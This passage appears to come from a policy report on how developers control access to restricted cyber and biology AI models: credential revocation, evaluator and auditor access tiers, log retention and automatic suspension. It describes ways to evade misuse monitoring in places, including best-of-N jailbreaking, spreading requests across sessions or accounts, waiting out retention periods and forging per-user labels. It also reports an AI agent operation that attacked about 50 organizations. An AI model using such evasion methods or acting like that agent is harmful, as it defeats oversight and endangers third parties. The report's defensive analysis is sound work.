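Neither OpenAI's Daybreak instructions nor the available description of Anthropic's system requires short-lived tokens. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to use an API key from the enabled project and doesn't say whether a token would work instead. It probably would, because OpenAI treats these tokens like service-account keys and applies the same project and IP allowlist checks. For Codex, workload identity is still in beta, and companies have to ask OpenAI to enable it.

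A company can also use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but it still needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI lists Bedrock names for GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red, but none for GPT-6 Cyber. If GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, is not on Bedrock, approvals and revocations for it have to be enforced in one fewer place.

OpenAI's mandatory controls for organizations therefore deal mostly with who gets approval, which project they use and, for GPT-6 Cyber, where the requests come from. Each customer decides how long its keys last. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, because a leaked key mainly costs the customer money. A leaked key to a restricted model may harm people other than the customer, so the customer has too little reason to accept the inconvenience of short key lifetimes.

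### When an engineer leaves

Suppose a company with Red approval uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to scan its code every night. The scan runs on GitHub Actions with a service-account key that never expires. The engineer who built the scan also has a personal API key for testing and uses Codex through the company's workspace. The engineer leaves the company on a Friday afternoon.

The company should first remove the engineer's ability to create credentials, and then cancel the existing ones. In the reverse order, the engineer could create a new key after an administrator had finished deleting the old ones. A sensible sequence is:

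1. The administrator of the company's identity system disables the engineer's single sign-on account and ends any open sessions.
2. An owner of the API organization removes the engineer from the project and the organization. The owner also replaces any admin API key the engineer could have copied, because its holder could use it to create new project keys.
3. A workspace owner removes the engineer's access to Daybreak in ChatGPT and Codex.
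4. A GitHub administrator removes the engineer's access to the repository. This has to happen before the new scanning key goes in, because someone who can edit the job may be able to make it reveal the key.
5. The API organization owner deletes the engineer's personal key.
6. The same owner creates a new key for the service account, and the GitHub administrator installs it. After a successful test scan, the owner deletes the old key.
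7. The owner reviews the project's remaining keys and service accounts for any that nobody recognizes.

Step 6 is the easiest to forget because the service account isn't in the engineer's name. Removing the engineer from every list of users doesn't disable a copied service-account key. The personal key in step 5 is easier to find. OpenAI records whether each key's owner still has access to the project, but deleting the key is safer than assuming it stopped working when its owner left.

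If the company has dismissed the engineer or suspects theft, the owner should delete the service-account key as soon as the first two steps are done, even if that night's scan fails. If nobody can tell which key the engineer took, turning Daybreak off for the whole project is a useful fallback, though it interrupts colleagues and may take 15 minutes. Archiving the project would be a mistake, because OpenAI can't restore it.

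OpenAI requires its own suppliers to disable a departing worker's credentials within one business day. If this company followed the same rule and the engineer left on a Friday, the engineer's copy of the key could work all weekend.

Short-lived tokens would make the engineer's departure easier to handle, because there would be no stored scanning key to replace and a token copied on Friday afternoon would expire within an hour. The GitHub administrator would need to act more quickly, because anyone who could still run the job could get a new token. The API organization owner would also need to check whether the engineer had linked any other repository to the service account.

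## Access for outside evaluators and proposals for graded access

An outside evaluator may need much broader access than a company that scans its own code, but for only a few days, whereas the company needs roughly the same access every night. The evaluator often gets a version of the model without the usual safeguards, as well as confidential details of how the developer built and protected the model.

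### Why evaluators are a hard case

Evaluators can't measure a model's capabilities if it refuses their requests. Developers therefore sometimes give them a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's credential could do the same.

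Evaluators also get more accurate results if they can see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. With those probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer trials to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer. But the same probabilities can help someone work out the model's size and design. Evaluators may also learn which tricks get past the filters, and those who work for several developers could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

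Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

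A developer can limit how long a thief could use a stolen credential by issuing credentials that expire daily and renew automatically. This is better than shortening the evaluation, since evaluators can still have four weeks for the work. But if someone has to approve each renewal by hand, a two-day delay uses up much of a one-week evaluation.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that developers, evaluators and governments could use to describe access. "Black-box" evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" evaluators see some of its internal workings, and "white-box" evaluators can see and change them.

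| Level | Access to the model | Confidential information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Send requests, read the model's written reasoning, use helpful-only versions, switch filters off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, list of safeguards and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
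| 2: grey-box | Level 1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Level 1, plus the model's tools and settings and the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3: white-box | Level 2, plus full access to internal calculations and direct access to the filters | Level 2, plus the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

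They match most of their security measures to a type of access rather than a numbered level. At level 1, the evaluator works through an API and cannot see the model's internals. For level 2, they suggest API access, confidentiality agreements, separation of duties and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the rest of the computer. White-box work at level 3 can also be done through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or on the developer's premises.

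The recommended controls for outside evaluators are temporary accounts that disable themselves, access only to what each evaluator's role requires, and audit trails of files opened and operations run. For the most sensitive documents, a developer can add reading rooms, escorts and background screening, or remove details that don't affect the results.

Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly feasible for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let government institutes in the UK and the US test several versions of their filters. Level 3 is more experimental, and when their paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

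The levels are a good guide to how much an evaluator could learn about the developer's secrets, but not to how much harm a stolen credential could do. The helpful-only version, the developer's most compliant model, is already available at level 1, and a criminal who wants help with an attack may gain little from also seeing the model's internal calculations. Hardware keys and short credential lifetimes should therefore start at level 1, because saving the strictest sign-in rules for level 3 would leave the helpful-only version with weaker protection.

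### What auditors need

An auditor examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors might need incident reports, records of computing use, meeting notes and interviews with staff. They also need versions of the model without safeguards. A low rate limit that is a useful protection for a customer's nightly scan could make an audit impossible, because auditors need to run large numbers of tests.

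For sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work on secured, monitored devices or at the company's offices. They borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, where a few people see confidential information but take no part in decisions it could improperly influence. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that one stolen account doesn't give access to everything. Auditors who mishandle information would face contractual liability and professional penalties.

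The developer shouldn't be able to watch or influence an outside auditor's tests, because it could then prepare its models to pass them. This conflicts with ordinary account security, in which the developer monitors the use of its models for misuse. For example, if the developer issues and monitors the auditor's laptop, it may see the tests. An independent party could do the monitoring, or the two sides could use an enclave that hides the tests from the developer and the model from the auditor. OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy tools, has tried such an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

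Brundage and colleagues grade audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 involves more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which would require ways to detect models or records the company had hidden.

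### Access that ends with its purpose

A June 2025 proposal for "differential access" to models with strong cyber skills aims to help defenders more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk models widely, offer riskier ones to vetted users, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. The proposal also includes ways to end customers' access, which may last for years because, unlike an evaluation, it has no natural end date.

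Getting access would work as follows:

1. A defender applies. For higher levels of access, the application may have to describe the intended use and name the people who will use the model.
2. The developer checks the organization's legal status, security practices and internal controls, and may run background checks on the named people. An independent body could do this instead, for instance if the applicant competes with the developer.
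3. The developer grants access, which may lapse unless the user passes regular revalidation, or end when a specific job is done, such as finding and fixing unknown flaws in one piece of software.
4. Users sign in with their login details and a hardware security key. For higher-risk models, they may have to use secured terminals in controlled facilities.

OpenAI's Daybreak already has tiers, vetting and, for individuals, hardware keys. Tying access to the completion of a job is less familiar and harder to automate, because software can enforce a date but can't easily detect when a job is finished. A company given access to examine an open-source library may fix some flaws and then discover more, or it may drop the project without telling anyone. The model's developer could set both a purpose and a final date, so that forgotten access would end by itself and a company with unfinished work could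 ask for an extension. The developer could then check whether the named people still work on the project, which would catch a tester who had moved to another team at the same firm.

Writing a purpose into the approval does little by itself to stop misuse. If the company's key works for any request, an employee can use it to examine other software until the key expires. The proposal would at least partly enforce the stated purpose by letting developers unlock particular abilities for a justified use, such as connecting the model to a new tool, while keeping the rest restricted.

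Secured terminals offer stronger protection against sharing and theft of the model's output. If the model runs only on machines in a guarded building and nobody can copy files out, a tester can't share access with someone outside the building or easily leave with a working exploit. However, a terminal can't be used for nightly scans on a customer's own servers, and researchers abroad may have to travel. It suits a short evaluation of a very dangerous model better than everyday defense. Under the proposal, the owner of such a model could run simulated attacks for defenders who can't get direct access and give them the findings.

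### Managed access to biological models

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for more advanced biology. Each tier requires separate approval, and Discovery has stricter monitoring.

An organization has to verify itself and describe its research and intended use. After approval, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access for chosen users. API access needs its own approval. Administrators have to be careful when they withdraw access, because a user with two roles can still use the model if either role allows it.

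At launch, OpenAI required applicants for access to GPT-Rosalind to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure, managed environments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, proposes more detailed checks. It sorts tools into four risk levels. At the highest level, users who want to download the full model would need a specific project that requires it. API users would need only a reason for access, because the developer can still monitor them and cut them off.

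The table compares the published criteria.

| | OpenAI's cyber models | GPT-Rosalind | Carter and Butchello's highest risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations, and individuals for the lower tier | Organizations, and labs at US universities | Anyone with a verifiable identity and a link to the scientific community |
| Evidence of purpose | Intended use, risk and benefit to others' security | Research and intended use | For API access, a reason to use the tool; for a download, also project plans, with evidence such as a grant or a colleague's confirmation |
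| Sign-in | Hardware keys for individuals; enforced single sign-on for organizations in the upper tier | No specific method on the access page | No specific method |
| Passing on access | Forbidden, but approved partners can build products | Internal work only | No further sharing of a downloaded model |

Cyber and biology access programs both check identity and purpose separately, but they look for different evidence. A penetration tester can show permission from the owner of the system being tested, but a biologist usually has no equivalent owner to ask, so Carter and Butchello rely on publications, funding and institutional support. They also suggest contacting a colleague who knows the project. This could work for cyber evaluators too, because an impostor would need to deceive or recruit a second person.

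OpenAI's published sign-in rules are stricter for cyber than for biology. This may be because a thief could cause harm sooner with a working exploit, which is ready to use, than with a biological design, which still needs laboratory work. Or OpenAI may just handle these details in private agreements with Rosalind customers.

The case for checking users may be stronger in biology, because checking content works less well there. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that keyword filters and output screening work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends opening some restricted content to verified scientists under institutional oversight, with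 limits on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for them. It also notes that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI biosecurity.

Credentials also can't protect a model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

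### The developer's power over its examiners

If a developer decides who evaluates its models and for how long, it can favor lenient evaluators or decline to renew access after an embarrassing report. Evaluators who hope to test the next model may also soften their criticism of the current one, even if the developer never refuses anyone. Regular revalidation could make this worse by giving the developer more chances to refuse access.

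Charnock and colleagues argue that broader and more stable access makes evaluators less dependent on what the developer chooses to show them. Evaluators who can return to the same model can repeat their tests, and developers find it harder to publish only their best results. Shared names for levels of access would make it obvious when a company offered less than its competitors, though each company would still choose which level to offer.

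Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that state when a company may restrict or revoke access, and independent mediation of disputes. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. They also say that payment shouldn't depend on the findings. They concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on the findings, and they call for payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the audited company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests one such model, a common fund that the leading developers would pay into.

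Governments can also demand access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, describes a draft under the EU's AI Act that would give the European Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This answers the objection most completely, since the company couldn't refuse, but it would cover only evaluations for the Commission.

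Time limits don't have to increase the developer's power. A contract could guarantee an evaluator 20 business days and allow the developer to end access early only for a stated security reason, subject to quick independent review. This would protect the evaluator better than open-ended access that the developer could withdraw at will. If access ends when the evaluation is complete, someone other than the developer should decide when that is, because the developer could otherwise declare the work finished as soon as the results turned bad.

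### The advantage of large institutions

Vetting is easiest for organizations with registered offices, compliance staff and well-known names. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South. In *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI named customers including Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, all large companies.

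Carter and Butchello reply that managed access can reach more people than open release. Many researchers lack the computers or technical skill to run a downloaded model, while an API provides the computing and is easier to use. Participants in their project recommended having a human review applications instead of relying on automated checks, and making access free or cheap for legitimate users. The framework accepts a reasonable explanation from applicants without the usual academic record.

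These measures cost money. A small laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to check even email addresses and affiliations consistently, so Carter and Butchello want funders to support shared platforms that vet users for many tools. Some scientists may still stay away. One interviewee said researchers might fear that identifying themselves would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

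The differential-access proposal also acknowledges that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Its main answer is to give access to security companies that protect many smaller customers, such as water utilities. This would spread the protection, but an independent researcher with an original idea would still need direct access. The proposal offers vetted researchers controlled online laboratories, but predicts that these researchers would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

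OpenAI has removed some of these barriers for biology. Tarre (2026) reported in June that eligible organizations worldwide could apply for GPT-Rosalind, and that those without an enterprise account could use a workspace managed by OpenAI. The separate plan for academic labs excludes the API and covers only US universities, so labs in other countries have to apply as organizations.

Access that expires has to be renewed repeatedly, which burdens small users most. A large company can assign an employee to handle renewals, while an independent researcher has to stop work to gather the same documents again. Developers could reduce the burden by sending reminders well before access ends and asking at renewal only about what has changed. A full new check would be necessary only if the user had changed employer or project, or wanted a more dangerous model.

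## Logging and retaining what vetted users do with a model

When a vetted user applies to renew access, the most useful evidence is what the user has done with the model. An ordinary audit log contains little of this evidence because it omits the user's prompts. A vetted user who misuses a model mostly takes permitted actions, so only the prompts show whether the user was testing a client's server or preparing to attack someone else's.

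The two entries below are invented and describe the same request. A conventional audit log might contain this:

```
time:     2026-11-12 02:10:44 UTC
account:  pentest-team (API key ending 7Q4)
source:   203.0.113.24
action:   call model GPT-5.6-Cyber
result:   success
```

An entry meant for detecting misuse needs more:

```
time:           2026-11-12 02:10:44 UTC
account:        pentest-team (API key ending 7Q4)
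user:           tester-07
source:         203.0.113.24
model:          GPT-5.6-Cyber
approved job:   client's payment server, until 2026-11-20
session:        58, request 14
request:        which remote-access tools does this product miss?
response:       answered in full (transcript T-90412)
agent action:   connected to 198.51.100.8, not on approved list
risk, alone:    low
risk, linked:   high (with sessions 51 and 55)
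delete text on: 2026-12-12
```

The developer's software can supply the risk ratings, but only the customer knows which job the tester is doing and which addresses the client has approved. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* therefore advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out. If this check is unavailable, the agent should not act. In the example, the check would have prevented the connection to the unapproved address.

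Even the longer entry doesn't prove bad intent. Penetration testers have good reasons to ask what a security product misses, and the address could be a typo, so someone who knows the job has to look into it.

### Why a series can reveal what one request does not

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they may indicate a planned attack.

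Repetition can also be a warning sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that checks each prompt separately can't detect this repetition.

Agents make it easier to split an attack into small pieces. In September, Anthropic documented an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

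To detect a stolen credential, monitoring software often needs a record of how the customer used it before. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief's requests may look normal one at a time, and the sign of theft is often a change in the pattern. If a key has been used to review the same company's code every night for months and is then used to ask about hospital networks, something is probably wrong.

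The developer also has to know which requests belong together. Grouping them by session number misses related requests when a user starts a new session, which can happen at any time, and grouping them by API key may mix the requests of a whole team that shares the key. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. Vetted programs have an advantage over public services because each account belongs to a person or organization the developer has checked, and OpenAI lets each person verify only one account. That advantage disappears if several approved users work together or if a thief has keys from different companies.

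*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models, and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use. But it rates them as ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A skilled state-backed group could probably vary its accounts, timing and wording enough to avoid many alarms.

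The retention period limits how far back the software can search. If a user asks Houze's first question on March 1 and the second on April 5, a system that deletes everything after 30 days can't connect them. An attacker who knows the period can wait until the first question is deleted before asking the second. Longer retention catches slower attackers but stores more confidential text. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping different parts of each log entry for different periods. For instance, it could delete the prompts after 30 days but keep the account, model and risk rating for 12 months, the period PCI DSS requires for ordinary logs.

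Keeping logs for 30 days would have been enough to cover the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. Bloomberg published its article two weeks after the group reportedly got in, so the logs of the vendor's traffic would still have contained the prompts from the first day.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to and responses from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule covers the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5, which share an underlying model. It applies on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company has since extended the rule to each new version, most recently Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on November 9.

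The change mainly affected businesses that had Zero Data Retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans. A business using Anthropic's own API had to turn on retention in each workspace where it wanted the new models, and could keep ZDR in its other workspaces.

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September, reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

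In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic has not shown that 30 days is the right retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues only for storing data for a "meaningful period". The case for some retention is fairly strong, since software can't compare a new request with one that has been deleted. The choice of 30 days over 15 or 60 looks more like a compromise.

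### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's approach. By default, it already kept logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, but approved customers could have their prompts and responses excluded. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), the company promised to keep offering this zero data retention option and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but disagreed about who should hold the text.

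Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarizes OpenAI's guide for customers who set up the system. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it describes the following process:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set the storage to delete them sooner.
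3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert without the text behind it.

Convective's summary suggests a possible weakness in the first step. Suppose the classifier labels both of Houze's questions harmless, and the sampling rule keeps one interaction in ten. The chance that the system stores both questions is one in a hundred. If an attacker sent 300 variations of a prompt, the same rule would store about 30, which should be enough to reveal the pattern. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, and a classifier could refer mildly suspicious requests that it would never block. Still, there is less to search in this system than in one that stores everything.

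OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on September 22, according to Convective. The company had promised a technical white paper the same month and has evidently written it, since its current description of its data controls refers readers to an appendix of the paper. OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing for projects that combine ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber.

The same description shows that ZDR has more exceptions than the August announcement suggests. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after telling them in writing, so a customer with ZDR today can't be certain of having it for the next model. If a model is ineligible, OpenAI may apply Private Retention, which means it stores encrypted content on its own servers and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. OpenAI may instead apply Safety Retention, which lets its staff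 read content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets businesses keep the required data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. The company developed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. The public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

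Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use Mythos and Fable models must still store their prompts and responses for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. For customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the entire data flow stays inside the cloud provider's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

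When a scan finds something suspicious, the software creates a report called a Safety Case. It lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the transcripts.

Until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic describes this exception as temporary and can withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. Anthropic doesn't list the restricted Mythos models among those covered.

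The table compares where the data goes.

| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored | All prompts and responses, 30 days | All prompts and responses, 30 days | Interactions that a classifier or sampling rule selects, 30 days |
| Who holds it | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, in its own cloud account |
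| People who can read it | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, under controlled conditions | The customer's staff | No one at OpenAI; customers investigate with their own records |
| What the developer receives | The text itself | An alert and monitoring data, without the text | The alert's category and severity |
| Status in late November 2026 | In force since June 9 | Public beta since November 23 | Phased introduction since September 22 |

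By November, the two companies' approaches were much more alike than in August. Both now let customers hold the text while the developer's software searches it for signs of misuse. Anthropic's version gives the software more evidence to search than OpenAI's does, but it also leaves customers with more confidential text to protect.

### Automatic suspension

If suspicious activity in a customer's API traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may also automatically suspend the customer's access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity while it reviews the activity. Those models include both of OpenAI's current Cyber models. During the suspension, the customer's requests to them return an error with the code cyber_policy.

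OpenAI's description doesn't include the thresholds. Publishing them would help attackers stay just below them, but without them a penetration testing firm can't easily predict whether an authorized test will trigger a suspension. OpenAI says it is still adjusting the system and that it may sometimes flag legitimate work.

A customer's program can attach a safety_identifier, a label for the person using the program, to each request. If every user has a different label, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the customer supplies no labels, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization, so one careless tester could stop an entire security team's work.

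These labels would let OpenAI tell apart the eight testers who share one API key at the evaluation firm discussed earlier, without giving each of them a key. But the labels are only as reliable as the program that adds them. Anyone with the key can invent a new label for every request, so that no single "user" reaches a threshold, or use another person's label and get that person suspended. The firm can prevent its own testers from doing this by having a central server add the label after each tester signs in. That won't stop a thief who has the key, so OpenAI also needs to monitor the organization's total traffic.

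OpenAI runs an additional check on each request from organizations with zero data retention (ZDR). It may reject a single suspicious request even if the organization hasn't reached the threshold for suspension, and the error can arrive in the middle of an answer. This stricter check makes sense because OpenAI has less stored evidence to examine later.

Customers who want access back before the end of what OpenAI calls "the 7-day period" have to contact support. An appeal may be awkward for a customer with ZDR, because the easiest way to show that the work was legitimate is to give OpenAI the prompts it would otherwise never see. OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to share them.

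Ordinary standards require scheduled log review, which is slower than an automatic threshold. If an analyst checks the log every Monday, an intruder who gets in on Monday afternoon has almost a week before the next check. At the lowest rate limit for Daybreak Red, that is enough time for about five million requests. An automatic threshold can end the intruder's access before anyone opens the log.

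However, the analyst may know that the firm has a contract to attack a bank's network this week, while OpenAI's classifier detects only a series of attacks on a bank. The analyst can also find misuse that never reaches a threshold, such as one tester quietly using the model for a private client. Scheduled review therefore remains useful after a developer introduces automatic suspension, particularly if the analyst can compare the model's log with the firm's list of jobs.

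### The customers' case against retention

Vetted users of cyber models have more to lose from stored conversations than most customers. A company that asks a model to check its software sends its source code, and the answers may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Someone who stole a month of such conversations from many companies could use them to plan attacks without needing access to the model.

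Storing the text with customers splits this collection into smaller ones, each with its own keys. The danger remains because some customers will protect their storage less well than Anthropic or OpenAI would. Convective warns that a company with zero data retention (ZDR) may still hold 30 days of AI conversations, which its own access and deletion rules must cover.

Stored text can also end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes The New York Times's copyright case, in which a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. Neither company has said whether a court hearing a suit against the developer could obtain logs that a customer keeps in its own storage. Forrester says Anthropic's rule brings safety monitoring closer to possible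 government access.

Some customers can't let a developer retain their data, even if they trust the developer. Many have to notify their own clients and change contracts before another company can store sensitive data. Banks, law firms and drug companies also restrict who may read certain documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes similar difficulties under European privacy law.

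Independent evaluators object instead that a developer that stores their prompts may learn their tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 under the 30-day rule because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### The case for keeping the text

Retaining logs mainly protects people who have no say in the contract. A customer suffers if its confidential code leaks, but if someone uses the customer's key to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. A customer deciding for itself would probably retain less data than the hospital would want.

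Stored text is also useful after an incident. In the Mythos Preview case, for example, investigators could use it to check the group's claim to have sent no cyber prompts.

These arguments support keeping the text somewhere, and letting the customer store it is often good enough. If an outsider steals a key, the customer has good reason to investigate an alert because it wants to catch the thief. The same is usually true if an employee misuses the model against the customer's wishes.

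Customer-held storage works badly when the customer is malicious. Suppose a criminal group sets up a company that passes the developer's vetting. The alert then goes to the criminals, who also control the transcripts and can report that the activity was an authorized test. The developer also gets an alert and can suspend the company, but it can't read the transcripts to check the explanation. Under Anthropic's standard rule, an approved reviewer could read them. For the most dangerous models, a developer could require customers to hand over flagged transcripts on request and cut off any that refuse.

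In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank has staff who can review alerts at night, but a small security firm may leave a Safety Case unread until Monday, which delays the response because the customer controls the evidence.

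Individual researchers have less choice. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic routinely keeps conversations from its consumer plans. An independent researcher working on an undisclosed flaw may therefore have weaker privacy than a company doing the same work.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Anyone can read the published rules, including the exceptions for flagged content and legal demands. Customers can also see which records arrive in their storage, when those records expire and, with audit logging, when the monitoring software reads them. They could also run an authorized test by sending a series of requests that looks like an attack and checking whether an alert arrives.

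The processing inside the developer's software is harder to check. The software has to decrypt the text to search it, so the company's systems have access to the text even if employees, as promised, do not. By early September, neither company had published the criteria its software uses to flag activity as unsafe or an independent audit of its design, so customers have to trust that the software sends out only the alert.

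The claim that these systems catch serious attacks is also hard to assess, because neither company's announcement includes figures for how many attacks its system detects or how often it raises a false alarm. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much detection OpenAI gives up by storing less text, or how much Anthropic gains by storing more. Gogia considers the approach technically feasible and expects verification to be the difficult part.

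Remote attestation could make some of the privacy claims easier to verify. A processor signs a statement that identifies the program it is running, and a customer can check the signature before sending any data. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and that others can audit them.

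In November, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, which processes requests inside isolated hardware with access controls that customers can verify. The system is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model is working on them. The company has not announced a date for wider use.

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to inspect that program to learn whether it leaks data. If OpenAI let independent experts examine the monitoring software, customers could use attestation to confirm that the version reading their records was the one the experts approved. The experts would have to inspect it again after each change, and Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties of these designs.

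## Government-approved users and the nationality rule of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. An ordinary account doesn't prove its user's nationality, so Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government began approving users by organization, which is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule but gave officials a say in who could use the models.

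### From the order to the restoration

Anthropic received the US Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It also had to cut off customers who used the models through cloud providers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

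The table shows who could use each model over the following weeks.

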